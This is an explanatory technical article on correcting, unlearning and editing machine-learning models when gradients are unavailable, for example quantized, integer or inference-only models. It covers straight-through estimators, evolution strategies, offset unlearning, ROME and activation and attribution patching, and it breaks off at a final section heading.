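# Correcting and editing a deployed model without gradient access

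## What is lost when a model has no gradient, and what remains?

Model correction means changing a machine-learning model after its training, usually because it does something wrong. A language model may name the wrong capital, a classifier may mistake delivery vans for ambulances, or a chatbot may recite text that the chatbot's owner has no right to keep. The aim is to change that one behaviour and nothing else. Any other change is off-target, and a fix that causes many off-target changes can easily be worse than the original fault.

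Most correction methods use the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the model's error with respect to its parameters, to work out which parameters to change and in which direction. Some models have no gradient, and for others the hardware or the terms of access keep the corrector from computing it.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, the entries of matrices that multiply the input as it passes through the network. A single layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and applies a simple function h, so its output is h(Wx). Each layer's output is the next layer's input. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they exist only while the model processes a particular input, whereas the parameters stay the same across inputs. A forward pass is one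 run of the model from input to output.

The loss measures how far a model's output is from the desired output, and training searches for parameters that make it small. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

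Anyone could estimate the gradient by changing one parameter slightly, running the model again to see how the loss changes, then restoring the parameter and repeating the process for the next. A model with a billion parameters would need a billion forward passes for a single step. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a few forward passes. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. At each layer, it multiplies the error signal from above by the layer's stored input x to get the derivatives for W, and by W to get the signal for the layer below.

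Storing x takes a lot of memory. Domingues do Amaral, Demaj and colleagues (2026), in *QScheduler*, give this as one reason why small devices struggle to train models. Training must keep each activation for the backward pass, whereas a forward pass alone can discard it once the next layer has used it. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) puts the memory needed to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter transformer (the design behind most language models) at about ten times that of a forward pass. At that ratio, an 80-gigabyte graphics card can train a model of only about 3 billion parameters.

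### A neuron with a threshold

Suppose a neuron has one input, x, and one weight, w. It outputs 1 if w·x is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With x = 1 and w = 0.40, it outputs 0, but the right answer is 1.

Raising w from 0.40 to 0.45, or even to 0.49, leaves the output at 0 and the loss unchanged. At 0.51 the output becomes 1 and the loss drops to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold. Gradient descent moves w by an amount proportional to the derivative, so w stays at 0.40.

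Unlike the threshold neuron, a neuron that outputs w·x has a derivative that shows which way to change w and how strongly the loss will respond. With the squared loss (1 − w)², the loss at w = 0.40 is 0.36 and its derivative is −1.2. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.52 and reduces the loss to 0.23.

Isolated corners in h are harmless. The most common choice of h, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. It has no derivative at zero, but people routinely train ReLU networks by backpropagation because the slope everywhere else is informative. Backpropagation becomes a problem when the slope is zero nearly everywhere.

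Without a gradient, the loss can still be measured. Anyone who can run the threshold neuron can try w = 0.60 and see that it works. The change must be large enough, because nudges of 0.05 from 0.40 would never reach the threshold, and the experimenter would conclude that w has no effect. Averaging over many noisy tries also gives a slope, though no single run has one. With random noise added to w from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the neuron fires in about 16% of tries at w = 0.40 and about 31% at w = 0.45. Evolution strategies (ES) depend on this smoothing, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. ES tries many random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that scored well. It is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses measured values of the loss and never its derivatives, so it needs many forward passes.

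### Three ways to be without a gradient

In some cases the model itself has no useful gradient. Examples include networks with hard thresholds, programs written by a learning procedure, and decision trees, which sort inputs using tests such as whether income is above 30,000. Raising that cutoff to 30,100 changes no answers unless somebody's income lies in the gap. The owner of such a model can usually still read and overwrite every parameter and record every activation (in a tree, the path that an input took; in a program, the values of its variables).

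Most deployed language models are quantized, meaning that each weight is stored as an integer of a few bits. If the activations are still fractions, an error signal can travel backwards through the network, since multiplying by W works the same way whatever numbers W contains. But the gradient may call for a weight to move by three hundredths of a step when the weight can only move by whole steps. The proposed change then rounds to zero, and the model stays as it was. *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026) calls this the stagnation problem. If the activations are integers as well, every layer rounds its output, and the error signal can't travel backwards either.

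A model can also be differentiable but run on hardware that supports only forward passes. Many small chips for neural networks lack the operations needed for the backward pass. Domingues do Amaral and colleagues worked with one of these, the STM32N6 microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, whose accelerator computes in 8-bit integers. The weights of the layers to be trained start out in flash memory, and once the program copies them into read/write memory, they can be edited like any others. Activations are in the chip's working memory during a pass, so whether anyone can read them depends on the software around the chip.

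Their simulations also give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model has integer weights as well as no backward pass. They trained the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to recognise types of land in satellite pictures, using only forward passes. With 4 random changes tried per training step, ordinary weights reached 75% accuracy and 8-bit weights 29%. The 8-bit runs had started at about 30% after a warm-up, so they had learned nothing. With 1,024 changes per step, the figures were 91% and 86%. 8-bit weights can only change in whole units, which makes each measurement cruder, so many measurements were needed to average out the error.

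Some hardware does not allow a model's weights to be changed. Taalas sells a chip, the HC1, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B largely hard-wired into it, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that it can run no other model. Taalas says owners can still adjust the model through low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product the chip adds to the effect of the fixed weights. An owner can compute gradients for those adapters on another machine, because Llama's weights are free to download. Those gradients might be slightly off for the chip's version of the model, since heise online describes the chip as storing it in 3-bit and 6-bit form, which changes the weights a little.

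A chip described as "inference-only" may be limited by its software rather than its hardware. Phone makers ship neural processing units (NPUs) whose software supports only forward products. But the backward pass through a frozen layer is also a matrix product with the same weights, taken along the other dimension. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote the missing routine for two Qualcomm chips, left the rest of the training on the phone's main processor, and trained adapters for language models by ordinary backpropagation. In their tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 8-bit weights gave noticeably worse gradients than 16-bit ones, and 4-bit weights made the gradient unusable, so they kept the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. Even when a model is differentiable in principle and the chip can do the arithmetic, the gradient can therefore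 be too inaccurate to use.

An outside user sends inputs through an interface and gets outputs back. They cannot read or change the weights and usually cannot see activations, so they can only change the inputs, filter the outputs or ask the owner, who could compute gradients, for help. For a while, some owners sold that help as a service, running gradient descent on examples that customers uploaded. OpenAI is now winding down its version. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

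The usual terms for access fit these cases only loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as seeing only inputs and outputs, grey-box access as also seeing some inner workings such as activations, and white-box access as having the weights, activations and gradients and being able to fine-tune. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that holds the logs, prompts and tool records of a system it runs but has none of the model's internals. Someone with this second kind of grey-box access may never see activations, so they could not use methods that read or alter them. The owner of a threshold network has full white-box access but no useful gradient. It is safer to ask separately what the corrector can read, what they can write, and whether a derivative exists.

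### Training without gradients does not make a model non-differentiable

It would be natural to assume that a model trained without gradients must be one that has none. This is usually false.

Taylor, Burmeister and colleagues (2016), in *Training Neural Networks Without Gradients*, trained ordinary networks using ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. Their method cuts the network into layers and lets the pieces disagree for a while. Each layer gets two sets of free variables: z, standing for the product of its weights with the previous layer's activations, and a, standing for its own activations h(z). A penalty grows with the mismatch between these variables and what they stand for. The method then improves one group of unknowns at a time and holds the others fixed:

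1. With z and a fixed, finding the weights W is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a straight line to scattered points, and it has an exact solution.
2. With W and z fixed, finding a is another least-squares problem.
3. With W and a fixed, finding z breaks up into a huge number of problems with one unknown each. When h is a ReLU, a few if-then rules solve them.

A Lagrange multiplier term added at the output layer brings the pieces into agreement as the cycle repeats, and no error signal travels back through the network.

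ADMM was attractive at the time because it was fast on large clusters. One test used 10.5 million records of particle collisions, and the network had to identify which collisions produced a Higgs boson. ADMM on 7,200 processor cores reached 64% accuracy in 7.8 seconds. L-BFGS, a gradient method running on a graphics card, took 181 seconds, and stochastic gradient descent (the standard method, which uses a small batch of examples per step) had still not reached that accuracy after seven hours. L-BFGS later reached 75%, which neither of the other methods matched. Taylor and colleagues presented the results as a proof of concept on a narrow range of problems, and the work is now mostly of historical interest.

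The finished model is a ReLU network with real-valued weights, of the same design that Taylor and colleagues trained by gradient descent for comparison. Anyone who has to correct it can therefore run backpropagation on it if they have the weights. The same is true of most networks trained by evolution strategies (ES). For example, Sarkar and colleagues used ES to fine-tune existing language models, including some from the Qwen3 family, which changed the models' weights slightly but not their architecture.

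The opposite can also happen. A company trains a model by backpropagation and then quantizes it for deployment, so customers run a version whose weights can no longer be changed by small amounts. Xu and colleagues describe this version as a static artifact. The full-precision original may still exist, in which case its owner can correct it and quantize it again.

### A language model with no gradient anywhere

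Sarkar and colleagues deliberately built the clearest example of a language model without a usable gradient. Their training method, EGGROLL, is a form of evolution strategies that builds each random change from two thin matrices, which reduces the compute needed to test it. Because EGGROLL needs no derivatives, they could design a network without usable ones. The network is a recurrent model that reads text one character at a time and carries a memory from each character to the next. It has 6 layers with 256 numbers per layer, and their formula for its size gives about 4.9 million parameters. Every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, the activations are also integers, and training never converts anything to fractions. The model clips any sum that runs past 127, and this clipping takes the place of the function h used in other models.

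Backpropagation does not work here because the smallest possible change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. A layer with 256 inputs adds up 256 products, divides the sum by 256 and keeps a whole number. Raising one weight by 1, the smallest change possible, moves the sum by the size of the activation it multiplies, typically around 16, which is a sixteenth of an output step. About fifteen times out of sixteen, the output therefore stays the same, and otherwise it jumps by one. The threshold neuron has the same problem, repeated here several million times. One could differentiate a smooth approximation of the model, but that would give the gradient of the approximation rather than of the model itself.

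The model did learn when Sarkar and colleagues trained it on a collection of general text. They varied the population size, the number of randomly changed copies that ES tests in each step, from 2 to 1,048,576. They measured the loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character, so lower is better. The best run reached 3.40. A Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with ordinary 32-bit weights and the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58.

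This impressive result shows that a language model can be trained from scratch with no derivative at any point, but it doesn't show that ES is better than gradients. The two runs used equal data, but the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The Transformer also used plain stochastic gradient descent, which few people would choose for that architecture, so its 3.58 was fairly easy to beat. A population of 2 did far worse than the large ones. Anyone who holds a copy of the model can read and overwrite all of its weights and watch all of its activations, so the only thing missing for a correction is the gradient.

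### Four kinds of correction

Corrective fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. It usually starts from the deployed parameters and takes small gradient steps until the model gets the new examples right. Since each step can change every parameter, practitioners often restrict the updates to one layer or limit how far the weights may move.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. The corrector supplies a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. A common approach raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

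Rank-one knowledge editing rewrites a single fact with one calculated change to one weight matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table that maps a key vector for the subject, such as the Space Needle, to a value vector for what the model recalls about it, such as Seattle. It computes a new value vector, for Paris in the paper's example, and adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to the matrix so that the old key produces the new value.

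In activation steering, the corrector adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer each time the model runs, without changing the parameters. This pushes the model's behaviour, for example, towards politeness or away from flattery. The vector often comes from comparing activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Each of these methods has at least one step that needs no derivative. ROME, for example, finds the new value vector by gradient descent, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains when it applies the method to Mamba, a recurrent language model. ROME then computes the change to the weights in closed form, by solving an equation once, and people often describe the whole method as a closed-form edit. The table lists the steps of each method in its usual form.

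| Method | Step | Does the step need a derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective fine-tuning | Run the model on the new examples and measure the loss | No |
| | Work out which way to move the parameters | Yes, by backpropagation |
| | Write the new parameters | No, but integer weights move only in whole steps |
| Unlearning | Measure the loss on the forget set and the retain set | No |
| | Find a change that raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set | Yes, by backpropagation |
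| | Write the new parameters | No, but integer weights move only in whole steps |
| Rank-one editing (ROME) | Find the layer that recalls the fact, by restoring activations in a damaged run | No |
| | Compute the key vector by averaging activations for the subject | No |
| | Gather statistics on the layer's other keys from ordinary text | No |
| | Find the value vector that makes the model give the new answer | Yes, by gradient descent on the vector |
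| | Solve for the rank-one matrix and add it to the weights | No |
| Activation steering | Record activations on two contrasting sets of prompts | No |
| | Subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector | No, though some variants optimise the vector by gradient descent |
| | Add the vector to the activations at run time | No |

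## Can a differentiable substitute supply the missing gradient?

Backpropagation stalls at rounded weights because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but it can continue if a nonzero slope is substituted at that step. The resulting gradient is often good enough to train quantized networks, even though it differs from the model's true gradient, which is zero.

### Treating rounding as if it did nothing

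The standard version of this trick is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville introduced in 2013. In the usual set-up, as Li, Ma and Cui (2026) describe it in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, the trainer keeps a hidden full-precision copy of the weights alongside the rounded ones. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Round the hidden weights and run the forward pass with the rounded values, so that the loss is that of the model as deployed.
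2. Run the backward pass from that loss. Wherever the forward pass rounded a weight, let the error signal through unchanged, as if rounding had a slope of 1.
3. Apply the update to the hidden weights.

The hidden copy avoids the stagnation problem because it stores small changes that rounding would erase. After 17 changes of 0.03 in the same direction, a weight that began on an integer has moved by 0.51 and rounds to the next integer.

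*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (Yang and Aamodt, 2026) gives an example with a single weight, w. The task is to find the integer closest to 0.7, and the loss is ½(round(w) − 0.7)². The answer is 1, and any w between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to it. The straight-through estimate of the slope is round(w) − 0.7.

Suppose w starts at 0.2. It rounds to 0, so the loss is 0.245 and the true slope is zero. The straight-through slope is −0.7, so gradient descent correctly increases w. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.07 per step and reaches 0.55 after five steps. It then rounds to 1, and the loss drops to 0.045, its lowest possible value.

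The slope is now wrong. It is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so gradient descent lowers w, although this cannot reduce the loss. Two steps later w is 0.49, which rounds to 0 again, and the loss rises back to 0.245. The weight keeps crossing the rounding boundary because the straight-through slope is zero only when the rounded weight equals 0.7, and no integer does. In a real network, weights that flip like this also add noise to the other weights' gradients, and the noise gets worse with fewer bits. A correction can therefore disappear from one training step to the next.

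If a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 is added to w before rounding, the average result is w, which has a slope of 1. This is why a slope of 1 works as well as it does. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) uses this to show that the estimator smooths each rounding operation separately. Smoothing the whole loss is better. In the example above, the loss averaged over the same noise is 0.245 − 0.2w between 0 and 1 and rises above 1, so its minimum is at w = 1, in the middle of the correct range. But measuring that average takes many forward passes, while the straight-through estimator needs one backward pass.

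People use the straight-through estimator because it usually works, but there is little theory behind it. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019), Yin, Lyu and colleagues studied a two-layer network with thresholded activations and unlimited training data. They proved that training settles at a critical point if the substitute slope is that of a ReLU, but that a slope of 1 everywhere can fail near some minima. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) still describes theoretical understanding as limited.

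### Using the estimate as a hint

An unreliable gradient is less risky if each step depends on measured losses. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach by adapting evolution strategies, which ordinarily try random changes in every direction. It draws part of each random change from the few directions that recent substitute gradients point along, then runs the model with the change and with its opposite to see which has the lower loss. If the loss is smooth enough for a second-order approximation, the average step never points in a direction that increases the loss, however bad the substitute is.

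Their analysis also implies that even a very poor substitute can be useful. With n parameters, one substitute direction and one pair of measurements per step, the best policy is to search only along the substitute once its correlation with the true gradient exceeds √(5/(n+4)). For a million parameters, that threshold is about 0.002, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. The threshold is so low because a random direction in a space that large is usually almost unrelated to the true gradient.

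Yang and Aamodt applied a similar idea to quantized training in 2025. Their method measures the loss a small step forwards and a small step backwards along a direction that is mostly the straight-through gradient, with a little randomness added. If moving in that direction barely changes the loss, the update shrinks to almost nothing, and if it raises the loss, the update reverses. This requires two extra forward passes per update. With 2-bit weights and a crude quantizer, the accuracy of a small image classifier rose from 62.7% to 70.1%. With a better quantizer, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 72.9%, which is well within the variation between runs.

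GradCodeS (Wu, Lin and Yao, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*) drops the hidden full-precision weights. A 4-bit model stores each weight as a code, an index into a table of 16 values. The actual weight is the table value multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. The same one-step change in code can therefore change one weight a hundred times as much as another.

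Their example has two weights with scales of 0.1 and 10 and loss derivatives of 1 and 0.6. Going by the derivatives alone, the first weight matters more. But moving its code by one changes the weight by 0.1 and the loss by 0.1, whereas moving the other code by one changes the weight by 10 and the loss by 6. GradCodeS multiplies each derivative by the size of the available move, and in this example the corrected direction lowers the loss about 44 times as much for the same distance in code space. Each training step then runs as follows:

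1. Adjust the scales by ordinary gradient descent, since they can take fractional values.
2. Run one backward pass, convert the weight derivatives into code derivatives, and take a step to a reference point, which usually falls between codes.
3. Draw several sets of valid codes at random, favouring those near the reference point.
4. Run the model with each set and keep the one with the lowest loss, or keep the current codes if none is better.

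Every state that GradCodeS accepts is a model deployable as is. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MASSIVE, where the model must convert short commands into a structured form and get every part right. PV-Tuning was the strongest earlier 4-bit method in the comparison.

| Version of the model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MASSIVE exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
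| 16-bit, before fine-tuning | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| 16-bit, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 63.1 |
| 4-bit, before fine-tuning | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit with a separate 16-bit adapter | 38.2 | 63.4 |
| The same adapter merged in and rounded to 4 bits | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit, PV-Tuning | 36.9 | 64.5 |
| 4-bit, GradCodeS on all codes | 41.6 | 69.2 |

Quantized Evolution Strategies, which uses only forward passes, reached 26.4% on GSM8K in the same comparison. The hint clearly helps the search, which selected guided candidates 68% of the time, compared with 38% for random neighbours of the current codes and 49% for candidates guided by the unconverted weight gradient. The advantage over 16-bit fine-tuning is less certain, because it appeared with 7,000 training examples, but with 167,000 the 16-bit model led by 55.9% to 54.5%. Wu and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and scored each one on the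 task it had just learned, so their results don't show how much else changed.

The merged adapter shows the risk of fixing the full-precision parent and quantizing it again, because rounding wiped out a correction that had worked. Rounding can also bring back content that an owner had unlearned. Li and colleagues explain such failures by comparing the loss surface to a flat-bottomed valley. Full-precision training ends somewhere on the flat floor, where small weight changes don't raise the loss. If the integer grid is about as coarse as the floor is wide, rounding can move the model onto the steep wall. A gradient measured at the full-precision weights gives no information about the wall, while one measured at the rounded weights points back towards the floor.

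GradCodeS and the straight-through estimator both need a backward pass through the rest of the network. Neither works on a chip that can't run one, unless the owner runs the backward pass on another machine.

### Training a copy

A decision tree, a program or a model behind an interface may have no rounding operation to replace. A corrector can still collect the system's answers to many inputs, train an ordinary network to reproduce them, and use backpropagation to compute that network's derivatives with respect to its input. These suggest which features set off the fault. If a classifier mistakes delivery vans for ambulances, for example, the derivatives might point to a coloured stripe. The corrector can paint out the stripe in the image and run the original classifier again to check.

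Derivatives with respect to the copy's weights are much less useful, because those weights have no counterparts in the original. Knowing that one of them should be smaller does not reveal which cutoff in a tree to move. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small network that predicts the loss from the original's parameter values, so that its derivatives refer to those parameters. They kept refitting the network to new measurements during the search. The quality of its gradients varied widely, but the guided search still made steady progress. The loss in that test was a simple quadratic, which is far easier to imitate than the loss of a language model.

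A copy can also miss the fault entirely. Suppose the classifier fails on one picture in 10,000. A copy that agrees with it on 99.9% of pictures still disagrees on ten in every 10,000, and the faulty one may easily be among them. Reproducing the fault would raise agreement by just 0.01 percentage points, so training only weakly favors it. A copy without the fault labels the van correctly, which leaves no error to backpropagate. The corrector should therefore collect extra examples close to the known failure and confirm that the copy fails on them too, though this check is not possible for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

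### Adding a correction to the output

The corrector can also train the substitute to supply the correction itself. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Their method takes two identical copies of a small model, freezes one and trains the other, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

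combined logits = large model + α × (trained small model − frozen small model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. At the start the two small models agree, so the offset is zero. Training applies an ordinary unlearning loss to the combined output and updates only one of the small models. If that model's probability for a forbidden word falls to a tenth of its starting value, then with α = 1 the large model's probability for the word also falls to a tenth, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

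This gradient is exact, unlike the straight-through slope. The large model's logits enter the calculation as fixed numbers, so training doesn't require the large model to be differentiable.

Huang and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to correct the 13-billion version. They first trained the larger model on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget 10 of them. The score measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. They tuned every method to lower the score on those 10 authors from 96 to about 39, the score of a model never trained on them.

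With the loss that simply lowers the probability of the old answers, the offset reduced the score on the 190 authors to be kept from 96 to 41, while fine-tuning the large model directly reduced it to 51. The offset did better on real authors, scoring 75 against 52 for direct fine-tuning and 85 for the original model. Overall, the offset did about as well as direct fine-tuning, but it lost more than half of the knowledge closest to its target, which would rule it out for a precise repair.

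The large model retains all its original knowledge. At α = 0.2, it repeated a supposedly forgotten answer word for word, and at α = 5 it produced gibberish. Each token also requires a pass through both small models, which roughly doubled the compute in this experiment. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses only one small model, trained to remember the forget set and forget the retain set. The method subtracts this model's logits from the large model's.

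Huang and colleagues describe their target as a black box, but the corrector needs the target's full logits, which they note commercial providers have begun to restrict. In its review of unlearning methods, *SoK* (2025) points out that the small models must also split text into the same tokens as the large one.

### Systems with no good substitute

Most quantized language models are made by rounding the weights of a real-valued model, so rounding is a small disturbance to a network that worked without it. Sarkar and colleagues instead trained an integer language model from scratch. Its owner could copy the integers into real-valued variables and use the straight-through estimator, but the backward pass would then ignore operations that the model may have learned to rely on. They mention an extreme case, a 2017 network by Foerster with no function h between its layers, where only floating-point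 rounding errors keep the network from collapsing into a single matrix product. Treating rounding as if it did nothing would give the slopes of a linear model. The owner of an integer model can at least test the estimate with little compute, by taking a step along it and measuring whether the loss falls faster than it does along random directions.

A differentiable substitute is less likely to help with decision trees and learned programs. Replacing a tree's sharp cutoffs with gradual ones provides gradients for them, but if the tree tests the wrong feature, adjusting the cutoffs slightly won't fix it. The same is true of a program with a wrong line. A differentiable copy can show which inputs matter, but the corrector has to find the change to the tree or program some other way.

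Users who can reach a model only through an interface that returns text have no logits to add an offset to. They can train a copy of the model and use it to search for inputs that trigger a fault, but even a perfect gradient would not let them repair the original, because they cannot change its weights.

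## How can the parts responsible for a behaviour be found with forward passes alone?

Someone who can run a model and overwrite its activations can look for the parts responsible for a behaviour by changing the activations of one part at a time and seeing how the output changes. This requires no derivatives, so it works on threshold networks and integer language models as well as on ordinary ones, but it doesn't work through an interface that hides the activations.

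### Removing a part or restoring it

The simplest test is ablation, which means running the model with one component switched off and measuring how much the behaviour changes. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately. Switching a component off can mean setting its output to zero, but the later layers may never have received a zero there during training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs disrupts the model less. Activation patching replaces it with the component's output on another real input.

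Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in whatever seems to trigger the behaviour. For the classifier that mistakes delivery vans for ambulances, these could be a picture of a van with a coloured stripe and the same picture with the stripe painted out. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input that produces the behaviour and save every activation. This is the clean run, even if the behaviour is a fault.
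2. Run the model on the altered input, where the behaviour disappears. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the altered input again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour comes back, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

If restoring one block's clean values makes the classifier output "ambulance" again, that block carries information about the stripe. Patching also works in the other direction, by copying corrupted values into the clean run to see which ones change the output. Both directions suit integer models because the model computed every copied value itself, so each is a valid integer.

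Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to decide where ROME should edit. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as one asking for the city of the Space Needle. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name. Write P for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P\* for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) for its probability in the corrupted run with activation h restored. Then:

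total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a Space Needle example in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.30, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.299, about a third of the total.

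Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. At that token, MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6, which is why ROME edits an MLP block.

They also restored early states while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, so that effect must have depended on the MLP blocks above them. A large indirect effect therefore shows that information passes through a place, but not that it is stored there. The location is also often imprecise, because tracing usually restores a window of five or ten adjacent layers at once.

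### How many forward passes it takes

A transformer with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP block, has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, or 1,056 components. Patching each component separately takes one forward pass per prompt, so 100 prompts take 105,600 patched passes, plus 200 for the clean and corrupted runs.

If each of the model's 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons, as in Llama 3.1 8B, there are 458,752 neurons to test. Testing each neuron separately at every token multiplies the number of tests by the number of tokens in the prompt. The table assumes 100 prompts of 20 tokens each and a machine that runs 100 forward passes per second.

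| What the corrector tests | Number of tests per prompt | Patched passes for 100 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1,056 | 105,600 | 18 minutes |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 45.9 million | 5 days |
| MLP neurons at each token | 9.2 million | 918 million | 106 days |

Testing each component with its own forward pass becomes impractical as models and prompts grow. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions (one for each neuron at each token) in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

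Many models without gradients are small. In the integer language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained, patching each of the 1,536 activations (256 in each of 6 layers) on 100 prompts takes 153,600 passes. An ordinary graphics card could easily run that many passes of so small a model.

### The gradient shortcut and its errors

When a model has a gradient, attribution patching can estimate all these effects at once. It assumes that the behaviour changes in a straight line as an activation changes:

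estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) × slope of the score with respect to that activation

One backward pass computes the slope for every activation, so each prompt needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 100 prompts require the equivalent of 400 forward passes instead of 105,600.

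This formula gives zero for nearly everything on the threshold neuron or the integer model. A corrector could use straight-through slopes in the formula to get a rough ranking, then check it by patching the highest-ranked components. But attribution patching can be very inaccurate even when the gradient is exact.

Kramár and colleagues described two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which occurs because attention weights come from a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and its input favours the first with a score of +6, giving that token a weight of 0.998. If the patch moves the score to −6, the weight drops by almost 1, to 0.002. But attribution patching multiplies the slope at +6, about 0.0025, by the change in score of 12, so it predicts a drop of only 0.03.

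The other problem is cancellation. A component may raise the score directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the two parts cancel and the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues reduced both problems by recomputing the attention weights exactly and blocking the gradient at one layer at a time, but they could not guarantee that no relevant component was missed.

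Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched component, which respond nonlinearly to the change, so examining the component itself gives little warning. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error varied from 7% of the range of true effects for Gemma 2 2B on a simple number-comparison task to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th in importance by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Their correction uses second derivatives, so it can't be used without gradient access.

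Attribution patching's worst failure so far comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared attribution patching's estimate of each layer's effect with the result of exact patching. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946), but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When directions were swapped for π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any alteration, while exact patching found a negative one. Leaving those cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. A user could not have predicted from the two models which one's estimates would be reliable.

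Exact patches can also be used to correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly, took the median error, and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from a few earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

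Even people who have gradients end up running exact patches, at least on a shortlist. Someone without gradients lacks a fast way to draw up that shortlist. This hardly matters when there are only a few dozen layers to test, but it matters a lot in a large model, where Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching beat every forward-only alternative they tried.

### Testing many components at once

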